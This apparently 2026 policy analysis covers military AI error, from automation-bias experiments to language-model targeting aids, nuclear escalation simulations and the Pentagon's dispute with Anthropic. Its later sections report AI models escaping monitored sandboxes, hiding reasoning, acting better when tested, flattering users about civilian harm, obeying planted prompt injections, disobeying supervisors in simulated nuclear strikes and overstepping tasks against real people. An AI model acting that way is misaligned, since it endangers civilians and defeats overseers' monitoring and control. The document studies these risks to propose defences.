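Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

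Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for people with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people defer more than having none, although the differences are small.

Changing an answer is not always a mistake, however. People got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so it was reasonable for many of them to take advice. The study is better evidence of who defers to a machine than of how many errors deferring causes. Its participants were also members of the public doing an online survey, who differ greatly from a trained crew.

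In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The description made hardly any difference to the public.

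The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is a poor measure of distrust because it appears to count everyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice, including people whose first answer was already right.

The West Point result suggests that future officers can resist bad advice when they are fresh and have the means to check it, but it doesn't prove that training works. The cadets were volunteers, were more likely than the public to study science or engineering, and took the test three years later. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it couldn't measure the boredom that worried the Patriot general.

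People did much worse when they couldn't check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them half the time, at random.

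Although the robot had told people that it could make mistakes, they reversed their answer in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online when it disagreed with them. In those cases, their accuracy dropped from an initial 72% to 54% in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than chance.

The experiment tested memory under conditions that made people unsure of themselves, and Holbrook and colleagues say it doesn't resemble real military procedures. An analyst can usually look at a picture again. A tool worth fielding also gives much better advice than a robot that answers at random, so an analyst who changes an answer will often be right to do so. The experiment does resemble strike approval in one way, because participants weren't told whether their earlier answers had been right, and analysts who approve strikes often don't find out either.

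In a longer trial, reported in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. They then had to decide how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their choice, and the robot and the human were about equally persuasive. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the trial measured influence rather than error, but cadets who change their minds twice in a few minutes are probably giving too much weight to whatever they heard last. An adviser that presented both arguments together might avoid this.

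None of these experiments used serving analysts with real pictures and a real workload. Kane and Chaudhry want independent laboratories to measure how carefully operators check a system's output when working at the speed of actual operations, which would provide the missing evidence.

### Reviewers who see the same evidence

A careful reviewer will still repeat the machine's error if both have the same misleading evidence. Suppose 10 of the 198 false alarms are plywood launchers good enough to fool anybody who looks at the picture. A reviewer who catches 90% of the other 188 leaves about 19 of them, plus the 10 decoys. A second reviewer of the same quality, working separately, reduces the 19 to about two, but all 10 decoys stay on the list. More reviewers wouldn't remove the decoys, but a heat-sensing camera might help, because a plywood launcher has no warm engine.

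Radar interference created a false track on the Patriot crews' display, so an operator who checked the screen would have seen that same track. A message from an air controller that a Navy jet was flying there would have helped much more than another look at the display.

However, people can ignore independent evidence. Kahn and colleagues describe how the British Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. There was substantial evidence that the software was wrong, but officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves. A reviewer should therefore have to record what the independent evidence shows before approving a target.

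### Measuring reviewers and keeping them independent

An army can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting flags whose correct answers it already knows. Airport security similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. If the army plants 20 known false alarms a day, after 30 days it will have 600 results, enough to estimate a 90% catch rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. At ten minutes each, these flags add a little over three hours to the 48 hours of daily review. The army should also plant flags that show real launchers, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every false alarm.

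None of the experiments above tested this method, but it directly measures what the table requires, in the reviewers' normal working conditions. It may also keep reviewers more alert, because they will see errors more often. The main danger is that a planted flag could reach a real target list, so the software must remove each one automatically as soon as the reviewer has answered. The planted mistakes must also resemble the tool's real ones. If they are all easy to spot, such as obvious buses, the army will overestimate its reviewers.

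Another option is to ask for the analyst's judgment before showing the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before people receive advice, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think harder reduced overtrust. But in their own experiments people did answer first, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Recording a first answer is therefore not enough. If the analyst and the tool disagree, the analyst shouldn't be able to resolve the case by adopting the tool's answer. It should go to somebody else or wait for another image.

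There is also the practical difficulty that analysts who see only flagged vehicles know the tool's classification before they look. The army could mix in an equal number of unflagged pictures, but this would double the work from 48 to 96 hours a day. It would also turn up some of the launchers that the tool misses, though only about one every three days. A quicker version would give all the pictures a 20-second first look, which adds just over three hours.

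A second reviewer who doesn't see the tool's output or the first reviewer's decision could reduce errors the most. Suppose both reviewers catch 90% of false alarms, wrongly reject 5% of launchers and make unrelated mistakes. The first reviewer passes about 105 flags, of which 20 are false. The second takes about 18 hours to check them and passes two false alarms and 81 launchers. The army then meets the ministry's limit, but it needs two more analysts a day and misses about four more launchers. The decoys show how quickly this benefit shrinks if the reviewers' mistakes are related, so the second reviewer should use a different source where one exists. A second review would waste staff time if the tool only directs analysts' attention.

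### Displays, training and practice

Showing uncertainty is easy, but the software has to show the right number. The hypothetical tool finds 90% of launchers, but only 31% of its flags are correct, so a display that put "90%" beside each flag would mislead analysts. The share of correct flags also changes with the base rate of launchers, so the army would have to keep updating it.

The two surveys suggest that such information helps some people more than others, since the cadets responded to the description of the adviser's testing and a comparable sample of the public didn't. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, and they cite research favouring designs that make people verify the output themselves. For the image tool, this could mean asking the analyst to mark the launcher's missile tube in the picture before approving the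 flag. This would take a few seconds and might catch a bus wrongly flagged as a launcher, but a good decoy also has a tube and could pass this check.

A display also needs to show what the operator's next action will do. In the F/A-18 case, an on-screen warning that "ready" meant "fire" could have prevented the shoot-down without any improvement in the radar.

The Army changed its training after 2003. Instructors now use incidents like the two shoot-downs and teach trainees to question how the system has classified a track. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer, and that crews moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events didn't follow the script. Crews who have practised only past accidents may not recognise a new kind of failure, so trainers should keep inventing new ones.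 Better training is probably the most expensive measure here, because the Army would have to keep people in the same job for longer.

A one-hour introduction to AI would be much cheaper, but might do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI deferred to it more than people with almost none. The survey didn't test a course, so this is only a reason to measure a course's effect before sending everyone on it.

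People who stop doing a task by hand also get worse at judging whether a machine has done it properly. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, argues that an operator who only approves a machine's actions will lose attention and skill. Hawley reports the same problem among pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls. Congress may ask for better evidence. According to Liang, the Senate committee's June draft of the defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills".

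Analysts can practice working without the tool on stored pictures, so that the army doesn't miss more targets. If they practiced on live pictures for one day in 20, they would see 10 launchers that day instead of 90. With stored pictures, the tool could keep running on the live ones, and trainers could score the analysts' answers. The practice would take 5% of the analysts' hours, and the army would still have people who could search for launchers if an enemy learned to fool the software.

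Hawley says that in a mass missile attack, operators who supervise too closely can be overwhelmed, and a high level of automation is clearly necessary. Operators should practise deciding when to switch on automatic mode, and recognising when the attack is over and friendly aircraft are back in the sky.

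## Using language models and agents in planning and command

An analyst who doubts a flag from an image-recognition tool can look at the picture again. Text from a language model is harder to check, because one page may draw on hundreds of reports that its reader has never opened. Such text is becoming common. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for language models, had more than two million users in one week, according to a September report (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Most of them were probably doing office work, but some tools are much closer to combat. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software built on an *agent*, a language model that takes a series of actions with other programs, with little or no human input between steps.

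### From reports to a ranked list

Suppose the army in the running example adds a language model that writes an entry for each vehicle on its target list. Its reviewers catch 99% of false alarms, so the list has about 88 vehicles a day. The work goes roughly like this:

1. A search program picks out drone logs, intercepted messages and other reports that seem relevant. It copies them into the model's input with the commander's priorities.
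2. The model writes each entry a word or part of a word at a time, choosing text that is likely to follow what is already there. Along the way it settles which reports describe the same launcher, where that launcher is and who is nearby.
3. The model puts the entries in order of priority.
4. If the commander wants a plan, an agent also calls other programs, for example to find free aircraft and calculate fuel, and works the results into a draft.

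The search can miss the one report that says the launcher left at noon, and the model can merge two launchers into one. The model can also invent facts, because it copies a real grid reference and composes a plausible one in the same way. If each entry makes *k* factual claims and the model invents a share *e* of them, the chance that an entry contains at least one invention is

$$1-(1-e)^k$$

If each entry makes five claims and one claim in 100 is invented, 4.9% of entries will contain at least one invented claim, or about four of the 88 entries a day. If three claims in 100 are invented, the number rises to about 12 entries a day. A wrong unit name may do no harm, but a wrong grid reference could send a missile to a farm.

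No armed force has published its own rate. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, in which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, models invented answers up to 94% of the time, so an analyst who asked about a nonexistent missile battery could well have received a description of it. Kane and Chaudhry don't name the models, and newer ones may do much better. Answering short questions also differs from summarising reports already in the model's input. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of *e*, though they are a good reason to measure it on real military reports.

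Language models also tend to give users the answer the users seem to want. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that a model might understate civilian harm when an accurate estimate would hinder the mission. Testers can check for this by asking for the same estimate twice, once neutrally and once with a note that the general favours the strike. If the estimate falls from 12 deaths to four when the evidence is the same, the note caused the change.

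An enemy can plant instructions in a document that a model will read, a technique called prompt injection. A captured file might contain an instruction for any AI system to list a headquarters as a clinic. A person would find this odd, but a model may follow it, because the model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text.

Agents can also go beyond their task. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), this happened in a small number of runs where the agents had internet access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar behavior in a 2025 study of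 12 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in which models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Those models are long out of date, but the UK AISI incident shows that the problem persists in newer ones.

### Advice that escalates

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Each model played about 13 games, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

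All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option, which a rule for simulating accidents then raised to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. Still, a headquarters would be unwise to assume that a model that gives restrained advice when there is no deadline will also do so as one approaches.

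*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, used simpler questions. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, in many versions, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of responses. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2% of responses, far less than Payne's games would suggest, so the figures from either study depend as much on the set-up as on the model.

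The models' inconsistency is more worrying for a commander than any average. Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Differences caused by language alone are harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), as summarised by Jensen and colleagues, gave nine models an identical crisis in different languages, and some of them recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Two allied headquarters working in different languages could therefore put the same question to the same model and get different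 advice.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that such games provide data about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also suggest, plausibly, that models escalate because they learn from text that shows little restraint. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

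*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) points the opposite way. It compared six models with people in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were similar to people's at first but later diverged. The models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about hostile intent. A model advising commanders this way might miss an opponent's preparations for an attack.

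The studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues are decent evidence that a model's advice can swing with deadlines, wording and chance. But neither study compared the models with human players or tested the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so a ministry would have to test for itself whether its current model is more aggressive than its own staff.

### The DASH trials

The best public evidence of operational value comes from three trials the US Air Force ran in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second and third, officers and software drew up plans for simulated combat, such as strikes on given targets with given aircraft.

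| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: plans produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3: time taken | about 19 minutes | under a minute |
| DASH 3: share of plans that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

The DASH 2 figures come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trial, said some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. But according to an official release, the software was about as accurate as people, although its developers had only two weeks to build it.

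*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which Henley wrote for the Air Force, reports far better figures from DASH 3. But these compare the best tools with typical human performance, and Henley doesn't say how many plans the judges scored. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't show that developers have fixed the kind of error Claude described. Organisers saw no invented facts, but Henley doesn't say which tools used language models, so the result may be due more to conventional planning software.

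Even if 97% of plans are good, a set of ten has about a 26% chance of containing at least one bad plan, so somebody has to check them. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check each plan. Staff take 16 minutes to write three plans, and the software is roughly 400 times as fast, but checking takes 15 minutes either way. The whole process therefore takes about 15 minutes with the software and 31 without it, so it is about twice as fast. That is still a large gain, particularly if more of the plans are good.

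### Whether models widen or narrow the choice

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the DASH work, argues that software gives planners more options. A bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for tankers and jamming, and software can work through combinations that a tired staff would not get to. An American lieutenant in the trial called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation.

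Rosen and Anderson-Samways hold the opposite view, that software narrows the choice before the commander sees it. Payne's results support this view. His models could make concessions in eight ways, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never did, even when they were losing. A president who relied on those models for options would not have heard about a compromise.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different choices. In DASH, the goal was fixed and the task was to find ways to reach it. Ten plans that differ only in their tanker routes still represent one idea. Payne's games let the models choose their own goals, and the models left out a whole class of answers.

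How staff phrase a question also affects the model's answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses and each time proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original options had left out. Staff could therefore ask for at least one plan that avoids force and one that gives up part of the objective. They could also write a short plan of their own before opening the model's list. That takes perhaps 15 minutes, which staff have in deliberate planning but not when a target is about to move.

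### Advice only, and narrow permissions

In *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, Solomon proposes barring language models from independently starting, approving or carrying out the use of force, choosing targets or changing the rules of engagement. A model could still advise, but an officer ranked lieutenant colonel or higher, or a civilian equivalent, would have to approve its output and record the question, the answer and a brief justification. Approving the 88 entries at two minutes each would take about three hours a day. The army would keep nearly all the help with reading and drafting but lose some speed.

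An advice-only rule prevents a model from acting on an error, but the error remains in the advice. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but he expects models to shape what human strategists discuss. Requiring human approval does little to limit that influence.

Agents need limits on what they can access and do. An agent that drafts target entries could be allowed to read three databases and write to a single folder, but not to edit the target database, send messages or redirect a drone. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore a written instruction or obey a planted one. After its own incident, UK AISI tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

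Narrow permissions probably offer the best trade-off among these options. Suppose an agent takes 30 actions an hour and only four affect anything outside its folder. If an officer spends a minute approving each of those four, approvals take four minutes an hour, and the other 26 actions proceed without delay. If text planted by an enemy fools the agent, the result is a bad draft rather than a bad order. The army gives up the fastest uses, such as an agent that spots a launcher and sends a drone after it without waiting for approval.

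### Open sources and second opinions

A model can attach a link to every claim, so that staff can open the drone log behind a grid reference. With five claims in each of 88 entries, opening all 440 links takes under four hours at half a minute each. If that catches 90% of invented claims, their number falls from about four a day to one every two days. Staff short of time could open only the links for location and nearby civilians. The method fails when the source is wrong, as the record of the Minab school was, and it can't help with advice that rests on judgment.

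An army can also compare answers from different models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal now offers all three. Suppose two models each make a mistake in 5% of entries and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong on the same entry about once every four or five days. Staff could concentrate on the eight or so entries a day where the answers differed because one model was wrong. At ten minutes each, this would take under an hour and a half, compared with nearly 15 hours to check every entry.

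Real models' mistakes will overlap more than that, because the models learn from much of the same text and would read the same false report. Comparing answers also works badly for strategic advice. If every inconsistent answer had gone to a person, people would have had to review 57% of the crisis questions in Jensen and colleagues' study. A consistent model also isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

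### Why reasoning records and tests protect less than they did

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep these records in a form people can read, so that an investigator could see, for example, that a model ranked a site highly because it misread a date. Storing them is cheap and causes little delay. But the records help only if they contain the reasoning that produced the answer, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reasons to be less confident that they do.

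Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did so on mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, while the earlier models AISI had tested managed six-minute problems at most. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

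Watching a model's actions is a weaker substitute for reading its reasoning than it used to be. In tests reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, against under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Strong barriers are therefore worth building even if a model might get past them, because it would have to do something conspicuous. Taylor and colleagues also say that some of the properties that make models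 possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

Tests have a similar problem, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will score better than its usual behavior warrants. In one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 21. When he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to about 7, and every model's score went down. The chance of success had been the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties were the largest influence on 12.

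Chupilkin announced the test, so his result doesn't show how a model behaves when the signs of a test are less explicit. Testers can still use his method by running the same cases with and without signs of a test and treating any difference in the model's behavior as a warning. Better still, they can mix test cases into ordinary work, as an army can do with planted flags for its human reviewers. Investigators should also have logs of every document the model received, every program it called and every answer it gave. Ordinary software can record all of this without relying on the model's own account.

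### Nuclear command

The proposed American ban on AI launch decisions would still let a language model summarise radar warnings or draft the president's options. Policymakers could bar language models from those jobs too. Warning data would then take somewhat longer to process, perhaps leaving the president a few minutes less to think. The simpler AI already used in early-warning sensors could stay.

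Another option is to limit models to supporting tasks. Panda and Reddie think models are well suited to writing scenarios for human war games, suggesting how an adversary might respond, and sorting through hundreds of pages of notes afterwards. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly says their main value is in helping people think differently about escalation. Limiting models to these tasks keeps much of their benefit and gives staff days or weeks to notice a mistake.

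A third approach is to judge each use separately. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Pentagon, US Strategic Command and the agency that maintains the warheads write a common method for assessing AI in nuclear systems. Assessors would measure how often a model produces made-up facts in realistic conditions, simulate attacks such as prompt injection, and test the model with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The proposal rightly treats a model that simulates ageing warheads as less dangerous than one that helps interpret a warning, though the simulation model could still leak secrets. It would also give the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, a place on or alongside the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal.

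FAS sets no maximum error rate, and its tests would face the same difficulty with models that notice they are being tested. Much of the work would also fall to the Pentagon's understaffed AI office. Until a method like this exists and there are enough staff to run it, limiting language models to supporting tasks is the safer choice. A model that read 100 routine warning reports a day and wrongly described one in 10,000 as an attack would raise a false nuclear alarm about every 100 days, and officers might have only minutes to work out that the alarm was false.

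## Buying AI: contract terms, suppliers' limits and deadlines

Armed forces buy most of their language models, and much of their other AI, from private companies. Their contracts therefore partly determine whether they can test a model, refuse an update or use the model for a particular task.

### Terms that raise or lower error

A contract for an image-recognition tool should set separate limits for misses and false alarms, and state the conditions in which they apply. If a ministry asks only for "98% accuracy" and launchers appear in fewer than 2% of images, it could end up paying for software that meets the requirement by never flagging anything.

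Payment terms can also change the error rate. Suppose the ministry pays $1,000 for each launcher found and deducts a penalty for each false alarm. The tool's original setting finds 10 more launchers a day than the stricter one and raises about 149 more false alarms, so the supplier earns more from the original setting unless the penalty is above about $67. With a $20 penalty, the supplier would choose that setting even if flags led straight to strikes, so the ministry should choose the setting itself.

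GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), a review of 13 purchases by four US agencies, reports that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. They have since added performance requirements and tried out several suppliers on small contracts before committing to larger ones.

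*Access for independent testers.* Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon relies on suppliers' own benchmarks, which they call a "rent-a-bench" model. Such benchmarks can mislead a buyer even if the supplier doesn't lie. If half the vehicles in the supplier's test pictures are launchers, about 98% of the invented tool's flags will be correct, but in the army's own pictures only 31% will be. The contract should let testers who don't work for the supplier run the model on pictures the supplier has never seen, both before the award and after each update. White House budget office guidance from 2025 also favours testing before and after the award, with data the supplier can't access. But haste can prevent such testing. To meet a deadline, the US emergency agency FEMA used an existing contract for a planning tool, and then couldn't require the supplier to do any testing after the award.

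*Rights to operational data.* An army's drone pictures and its analysts' corrections are the best material for finding a tool's mistakes and training a better version. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts don't secure the rights. Maven officials told GAO that they still needed more training after holding a two-day meeting on data rights. Suppliers will probably charge more for these rights, because the rights make them easier to replace. But an army that can't replace its supplier has little bargaining power over price. The US Army turned down one proposal to supply targeting software for its new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

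A contract could require the supplier to give the army advance notice of changes and let it return to an earlier version. Suppose an update raises the tool's false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%, and the supplier takes three weeks to fix it. The army gets 792 extra false alarms a day, or about 16,600 in all. If it can return to the earlier version after one day, it gets only 792. With advance notice, it could test the new version on stored pictures and perhaps avoid even those. But the supplier has to keep the old version secure and compatible with other software, which costs money, and the army temporarily loses whatever the update improved.

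These terms matter most when the model runs on the supplier's own servers, because an army with its own copy can decide when to replace it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Claude models on Pentagon systems are static, and Anthropic can't alter them or shut them down. The department and its cloud providers must test each new model before it replaces the old one.

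A supplier with many customers will often learn of a fault before most of them do. The contract could require it to warn the army within a set time of confirming a fault, such as three days. The penalty for reporting late should be heavier than the penalty for the fault itself, or the supplier will have a reason to hide the fault.

Buyers also fail to pass on what they learn. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. GAO found that the staff hadn't documented this feedback and that FEMA had kept the supplier for another year. None of the four agencies, including the Pentagon, required officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, but all four accepted GAO's recommendation to start. Only four of the 13 purchases were military, and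 GAO didn't choose the 13 to be representative, so they are examples of how contracts go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### The January strategy and Memorandum 11

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy calls for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. It also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days, a deadline that passed on July 8. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Taken literally, this would let the board waive the Pentagon's own manual on testing AI, but not tests that Congress has required.

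The strategy says the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", which fits badly with a right to return to an earlier version. But its requirement that programme managers insist on modular designs should help reduce error. Other companies must be able to replace a component without the main contractor's help, so an army can drop a model that performs badly without rebuilding everything around it.

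The 30-day goal looks hard to reach. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting security authorisation for a system in under six months. They also say the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, pairs faster adoption with an aim it calls assurance. AI for national security must be:

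- reliable, meaning that it performs as required under given conditions;
- robust, meaning that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use;
- steerable, meaning that people can shape its behaviour towards chosen objectives;
- controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and correct it.

These are sensible aims, but the memorandum sets no error rates for them. It gave officials until October 3 to submit standard test methods and ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office to lead assurance and provides no money for that work. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects the memorandum's aims to become contract requirements, which would at least give officials a chance to add error rates.

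The memorandum also bars companies from having the ability to prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modifications is a strong form of the notice term. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

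Kane and Chaudhry read this as an order to drop suppliers that restrict how the military uses their products. The text is less clear. It never mentions usage policies, and a written promise not to use a model for some purpose gives the supplier no technical means of stopping that use. But an official could easily decide that a contractual ban "prevents use", so a supplier that wants to warn the Pentagon against an unreliable use has a reason to soften the warning.

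### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

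Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It thought Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI can do things existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better accuracy could eventually resolve the concerns about warfare and unintended collection, but it wouldn't fix a gap in the law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

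The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how to use lawful tools, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be a serious problem in combat. If launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average, as in the earlier examples, 63% of them would move during a half-hour wait for permission. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

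On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Yet on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract.

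Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

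The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from defence work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

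Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would. Neither case was about whether Claude is accurate enough to choose targets. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

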